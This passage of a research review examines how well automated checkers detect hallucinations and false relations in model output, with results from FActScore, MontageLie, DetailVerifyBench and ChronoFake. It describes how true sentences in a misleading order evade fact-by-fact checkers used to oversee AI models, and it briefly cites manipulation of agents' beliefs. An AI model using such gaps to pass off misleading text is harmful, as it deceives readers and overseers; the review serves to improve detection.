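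| | Recall | F1 | F1 with a Wikipedia passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | 74.3 | 81.5 | 98.0 |
| Unverifiable claim about a real entity | 55.2 | 70.5 | 87.9 |
| Wrong single fact | 31.8 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Confused or misinterpreted facts | 16.7 | 26.9 | 52.2 |

The detector was much better at catching invented entities than false claims about real ones. For example, a response contains a wrong fact if it lists TF-IDF, a real method for weighting words, among pre-trained language models. The last type includes mixing up two people or events and reversing a cause and its effect. Xu and colleagues found that the detector often labelled errors of the last two types as "no hallucination", so it was failing to detect them as well as to classify them. They attribute this mainly to missing background knowledge.

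These categories do not separate relations from attributes, since a wrong date and a wrong employer both count as wrong facts. Each category also has only 54 to 74 examples. The result still fits the idea that a detector can use an unfamiliar name as a cue, which is missing when a false claim is about familiar things. But the detector that Mishra and colleagues tested on FAVABENCH had about as much trouble with inventions as with relations. The errors in that test occurred naturally, and the inventions that GPT-4o planted for Xu and colleagues may have been easier to recognise.

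### Errors that a model really made

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared natural and planted errors directly. Gemini 3 Pro wrote captions of about 200 words for 1,000 images, divided equally among screenshots, natural scenes, charts, film frames and posters. Annotators corrected the captions with as few changes to the wording as possible, so that software could identify exactly which words had been wrong. About 90% of the captions for film frames and posters had errors, compared with 26% for natural scenes.

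Mistakes about spatial relations were the most common kind overall and dominated in film frames and posters. In screenshots and charts, Gemini most often misread text. These comparisons are based on shares of errors, so they don't show how likely each kind of claim is to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues then gave each picture and uncorrected caption to other models, which had to copy the caption and mark the wrong words. They made a second version of the test by planting errors in the corrected captions. To make these hard to find, they had GPT-5.2 look for them without the picture and removed any that it caught. The table shows the percentage of wrong tokens of each kind that three of the models marked:

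| | Gemini 3.1 Pro: real | planted | GPT-5.4: real | planted | Qwen3.5-397B: real | planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 13 | 62 | 12 | 56 | 14 | 69 |
| Kind of object | 17 | 63 | 11 | 58 | 22 | 65 |
| Number | 17 | 59 | 13 | 63 | 26 | 65 |
| Colour | 11 | 73 | 7 | 70 | 22 | 79 |
| Shape | 21 | 62 | 11 | 57 | 21 | 57 |
| Material | 22 | 57 | 9 | 63 | 37 | 67 |
| Misread text | 37 | 87 | 26 | 86 | 38 | 89 |

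In real errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 87% of the wrong tokens about spatial relations, 89% of those about colour and 83% of those about the kind of object. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on spatial relations than on colours, materials or kinds of object. Only Qwen clearly did worst on spatial relations. All three caught misread text more easily, perhaps because a model can check a written word letter by letter.

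The models also missed false mentions of objects. One caption mentioned a Safari icon in the row of icons at the bottom of a Mac's screen, where it normally appears. The icon was absent, but most of the models failed to mark the error. As with POPE's adversarial questions, an existence claim can be hard to check when the missing object is one we would expect to see.

These figures are the best evidence that detectors have no particular trouble with relations, at least for positions in pictures. The benchmark has no category for actions, so it does not show whether detectors notice when a caption swaps who does what. It also scores by token, so a model gets only partial credit for marking part of a wrong phrase.

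Planted errors were far easier to catch than real ones in every category in the table. Wang and colleagues explain that a planted error is a small change to a clean text, while a real one is tied to how the model wrote the caption. The way the errors were selected probably matters too. Every real error involves something that a strong vision model saw wrongly, so other models are likely to find it hard to see. Many planted errors replace a detail that Gemini had described correctly.

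The order of difficulty also differs between planted and real errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher at finding planted colour errors than planted spatial errors, but slightly lower at finding real colour errors than real spatial errors. *Halluverse-M3* and *HAD* rely on planted errors, so the order they report for entities and relations may not hold for mistakes models make on their own.

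## Does checking a text one fact at a time miss false relations between the facts?

Checking a text one fact at a time misses false relations that the text implies but doesn't state. The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into small facts and verify each one. This can catch a false relation inside a single fact, such as "Messi played for Chelsea", but not a false order or cause that a reader infers from how true facts are arranged. A model that reads the whole text can catch some of these, but in the main test of the problem, the best model did only moderately better than guessing.

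### Split, retrieve, judge, average

The standard method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. A language model first splits a text into atomic facts. For each fact, a search tool retrieves passages from a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia. A second language model reads the passages and judges whether the fact is true. The score of the text is

(facts that the source supports) ÷ (all facts in the text)

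and a model's score is the average over all its answers, leaving out refusals.

Min and colleagues had good reason to check individual facts, since about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed true and false information, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. Human checkers found support for 58% of ChatGPT's atomic facts. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model, and checking a biography by hand cost about $4. For each of the three systems that people had also checked, the best automatic method came within two percentage points of the human score.

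The formula gives every fact the same weight and scores each one separately. Equal weighting causes some problems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that VeriScore, a later method of the same kind, gives credit for irrelevant or repeated facts. Removing the irrelevant ones lowered the scores of models that write long biographies by 4 to 7 points. Scoring facts separately causes a different problem. Min and colleagues partly anticipated it when they warned that FActScore may not suit human-written text containing "intentional or implicit deception".

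### True sentences in a misleading order

Suppose a source says that a city runs 400 buses, that bus ridership fell by a fifth when a new metro line opened, and that the city then raised fares to cover the lost income. A model summarises this as "The city runs 400 buses. A new metro line opened. The city raised bus fares. Bus ridership fell by a fifth."

Every sentence is true, so the summary scores 4 out of 4. But most readers would conclude that the higher fares drove passengers away, when the loss of passengers led to the higher fares. The false claim is about how two facts are related, and it is not on the list of facts to check. A better judge would not help, because it would still receive the facts one by one.

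If the summary had said "ridership fell because the city raised fares", the splitter might have kept this as one fact, which the judge could have rejected, or split it in two and dropped the "because". *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) makes the related objection that checkers using formal logic accept any claim that follows from trusted premises, even if readers would also take it to imply something false.

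### MontageLie

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. The benchmark starts from 1,303 source texts, each with a true summary. About half are transcripts of television episodes and the rest are literary texts. GPT-4o mini broke each summary into a list of events in chronological order. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary from the shuffled events, adding them one at a time, each as the next thing that happened. In one example, Mike was violent before Amy left him and went out with John, but the new summary suggests that her outing with John provoked the violence.

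The four levels of difficulty depend on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order, and the lies closest to the true order are the most difficult. Five events form ten pairs, so a version with nine pairs reversed has a shuffle degree of 0.9. The easy lies have a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, the medium ones 0.55 to 0.65, the hard ones 0.30 to 0.40 and the extreme ones 0.05 to 0.15.

A checker could do well on such a test just by penalising any summary that tells events in a different order from the source. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retell every true and false summary in another narrative style, such as with a flashback, while keeping its meaning. Two annotators checked the false summaries and the retellings for 50 of the sources. At every level, at least 96% of the false summaries differed in meaning from the true one, and at least 98% kept the same events.

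The table gives each checker's AUC-ROC for telling true summaries from reordered ones, in per cent, where guessing would give 50%:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
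| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore's result follows from its formula, which averages over the facts in a text regardless of their order. A true summary and a reordered one that split into the same facts therefore get the same score. A checker that always scores the two versions equally has an AUC-ROC of exactly 50%. The small departures from 50% presumably come from differences in how the model split or judged the two texts.

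AlignScore does slightly better, but this may have little to do with order. ROUGE, a simple measure of how many words two texts share, reached about 54%, so the true and false summaries probably differ a little in wording.

A judge that receives both whole texts has all the information it needs, so its errors come from failing to use that information rather than from a limit built into the method. Stronger models failed less often. In the Qwen3 family, the average rose steadily from 50.9% with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5% with 32 billion. The instructions may also have contributed to the errors, because Zheng and colleagues adapted them from a general template for rating consistency instead of writing them to test for a false order.

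### Adding a check on order

Zheng and colleagues propose a method called DoveScore, which keeps the splitting but adds a check on the order of events. A language model sorts the facts into events ("the city raised bus fares") and descriptions ("the city runs 400 buses"), and checks each one against the source. It then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary. The score is

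α × (share of events correct) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions correct)

where α is the share of facts that are events.

In the bus example, three of the four facts are events, so α is 0.75. All the facts are correct, but one of the three pairs of events is in the wrong order. The score is therefore 0.75 × 1 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, while the FActScore is 1.

DoveScore averaged 65.3%, over 8 points higher than the best method that checks separate pieces and nearly 15 points higher than FActScore with the same model. It averaged only one point higher than GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, and did slightly worse than it on the extreme lies.

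The formula may explain this weakness. It measures how many pairs are out of order, but a single swapped pair can mislead readers. In a summary with ten events, swapping two adjacent events reverses one of the 45 pairs and lowers the order score by only about 2%, even if the swap reverses cause and effect.

MontageLie has other limits. A model wrote all the lies, they are in English, and they come from television and literature, where the order of events matters more than in most reference articles. The judges are models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones, which may do much better.

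### Newer tests

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, tested checkers on the same kind of error in factual articles. Their benchmark, ChronoFake, has 30,706 articles that a program assembled from real events in Wikipedia. About a third put the events in a false order. One places the 1868 opening of an Australian post office after its 1869 closure and 1910 reopening. Half of the true articles use flashbacks, so a checker can't assume that an article is false because it tells events out of order.

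Two existing methods that retrieve outside evidence classified 75% and 77% of the articles correctly, compared with about 68% for always answering "true". Wang and colleagues' method works out the order of events that an article asserts and compares it with the dates in the evidence. It classified 89% correctly.

That is a large gain, but two other results make it less impressive. The best of the existing methods reached 82% using only the text of the article, so the false articles must contain clues that have nothing to do with evidence. And when Wang and colleagues trained their method on two other collections of fake news instead of ChronoFake, its accuracy fell to 70%, barely better than always answering "true". (They did not compare it with a leading general model that reads the whole article along with the evidence.)

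Models also distort relations when no program has shuffled the events. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three small commercial models, including GPT-5.4 mini, rewrite about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator. They looked for changes to who did what to whom, or why. One kind of change turns "died from the shelling" into "there was shelling, and there were deaths".

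A claim-by-claim check found no contradictions with the article in 562 of 1,445 stories about non-neutral events. A model judge still flagged 34% of those 562 for distorting responsibility or cause. These rewrites had removed a link or left out who was responsible, so no single claim was false.

The 34% estimate is probably too high, because two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories, or about 5%. Across all the articles, two judges agreed on a distortion in 6.4% of the stories but only 0.4% of the summaries. Three of the researchers relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed. They mostly agreed on whether something had changed, but not on whether the narrator's point of view justified the change, so there may be no clear right answer for a checker to find for relations like these.

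### How finely to split

Splitting a text more finely makes each piece easier to check but removes more of what connects it to the rest. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) study one form of this problem, ambiguous names. "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships" can look true if the checker retrieves a page about a different Ann Jansson. They propose facts with just enough detail to stand alone, such as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal". They use GPT-4 Turbo to identify ambiguous names and add a short description to each.

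They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic checker correctly judged 68.7% of the plain atomic facts and 74.7% of the rewritten ones. Two simpler ways of adding context gave 73.4% and 76.2%. Their method raised accuracy more on false claims, from 22.4% to 38.8%, but the checker still accepted most of them. Many of these errors are false relations, since they attach one person's achievement to another.

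Extra context can also lead a checker to reject supported information. If the fact being checked is that an album is a compilation released in 2018, and the source confirms only the date, the checker will reject the entire fact. Gunjal and Durrett found that the two simpler methods caused this problem for 1.7% and 9.6% of claims.

Checking larger pieces can instead miss a false part among true ones. *FActScore* gives the example of sentences that are partly true, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker often accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), the best size depends on the model that does the checking, and training the splitter to suit its checker has raised F1 by up to 6.24 points.

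Another option is to keep each fact small but attach its context. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) write each fact as a triple with optional qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year and one for the exclusion. The checker can then reject the year without rejecting the population. Qualifiers can also record a cause or a sequence, but only if the text states one.

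Liu and colleagues compared this with plain triples, with self-contained sentences and with no splitting at all, on short but complex claims that came with evidence. These are the F1 scores for two sizes of Qwen3.5, in per cent:

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain triples | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Sentences | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| Triples with qualifiers | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Whole claim, no splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |

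Adding qualifiers recovers much of what plain triples lose, but both models did best when they judged the whole claim. Splitting makes the checker too strict, because it rejects a claim if it rejects any one piece. However, these claims are short and came with their evidence, so the test can't show whether splitting helps with its main purpose, which is finding evidence for each part of a long text.

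In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested when splitting a claim into parts helps a model check it. On 399 rumours from social media, Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 0.56 when it judged each rumour whole. This rose to 0.63 when the researchers split the rumour, gave the model evidence that people had picked out for each part, and told it which parts were true. When the model had the same evidence but not those verdicts, F1 was 0.55. On another dataset, where the model got the parts of each claim but no matching evidence or verdicts, splitting lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. The gain therefore depended on help that an automatic checker would not normally have.

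Akhter and colleagues also tried judging the separate parts with a graph neural network, a model that works on a network of linked posts and evidence. It scored 46%, compared with 57% for Qwen3-14B without special training. Representing links explicitly was therefore not enough to beat a general language model, at least with so little training data.

### The cost of checking links

A ChatGPT biography with 35 atomic facts has 595 pairs of facts, so checking the links between every pair would take 17 times as many judgments as FActScore makes. DoveScore avoids this by having a model sort the whole list of events at once, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge may be less accurate than comparing pairs.

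Even checking single facts takes many steps. SAFE, another method of this kind, runs web searches for every fact. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore extracts and checks all the claims in about one pass of a small model, once it has the evidence. Checking a text as a whole also takes less computation than checking each fact separately, but a single score for the text doesn't show which relation is wrong.

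Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) note in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* that existing automated methods have no dedicated check on causes. To check them, they extract the links between events from a claim and from the evidence, then use rules to look for contradictions. They present their results as a first baseline.

### Separate checks or better judges?

People who rely on automated checks to oversee AI models could respond to this problem by adding checks designed for relations or by having stronger general models read whole texts.

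The best argument for checking relations separately is that even a better judge can't catch a false relation it is never shown. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that most work on long answers still treats them as flat lists of facts, so the weakness is widespread. Adding a check on the order of events raised scores on MontageLie, and comparing timelines raised them on ChronoFake, at least after training on similar articles. Such checks can also show which events are in the wrong order. Tri-HE offers some support from images, since GPT-4 agreed better with people when it judged answers triple by triple than sentence by sentence.

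A general judge that reads the whole text could also be misled by a false story, just as a human reader could. According to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a model that combines true fragments into a narrative can mistake a relation it has inferred for one that the fragments establish.

Direct comparisons support the case for general judges. When both used the same model, the order check beat judging the whole text by only one point on MontageLie, although nobody had told the whole-text judge to look at order. On short claims, judging the whole claim beat every method of splitting it. Larger judges also did better within each model family on MontageLie, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A general judge can in principle also notice relational errors that nobody has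 built a check for, such as a missing culprit.

These results are good evidence against relying on fact-by-fact scores alone, but weaker evidence for building a separate check for each kind of relation. A simpler option is to keep the fact-by-fact check for names, dates and numbers, and have a strong model read the whole text beside its source and list any claims about order, cause or responsibility that the source does not support. Comparing this option with DoveScore on MontageLie, using the same current model for both, would show whether the separate check still helps.
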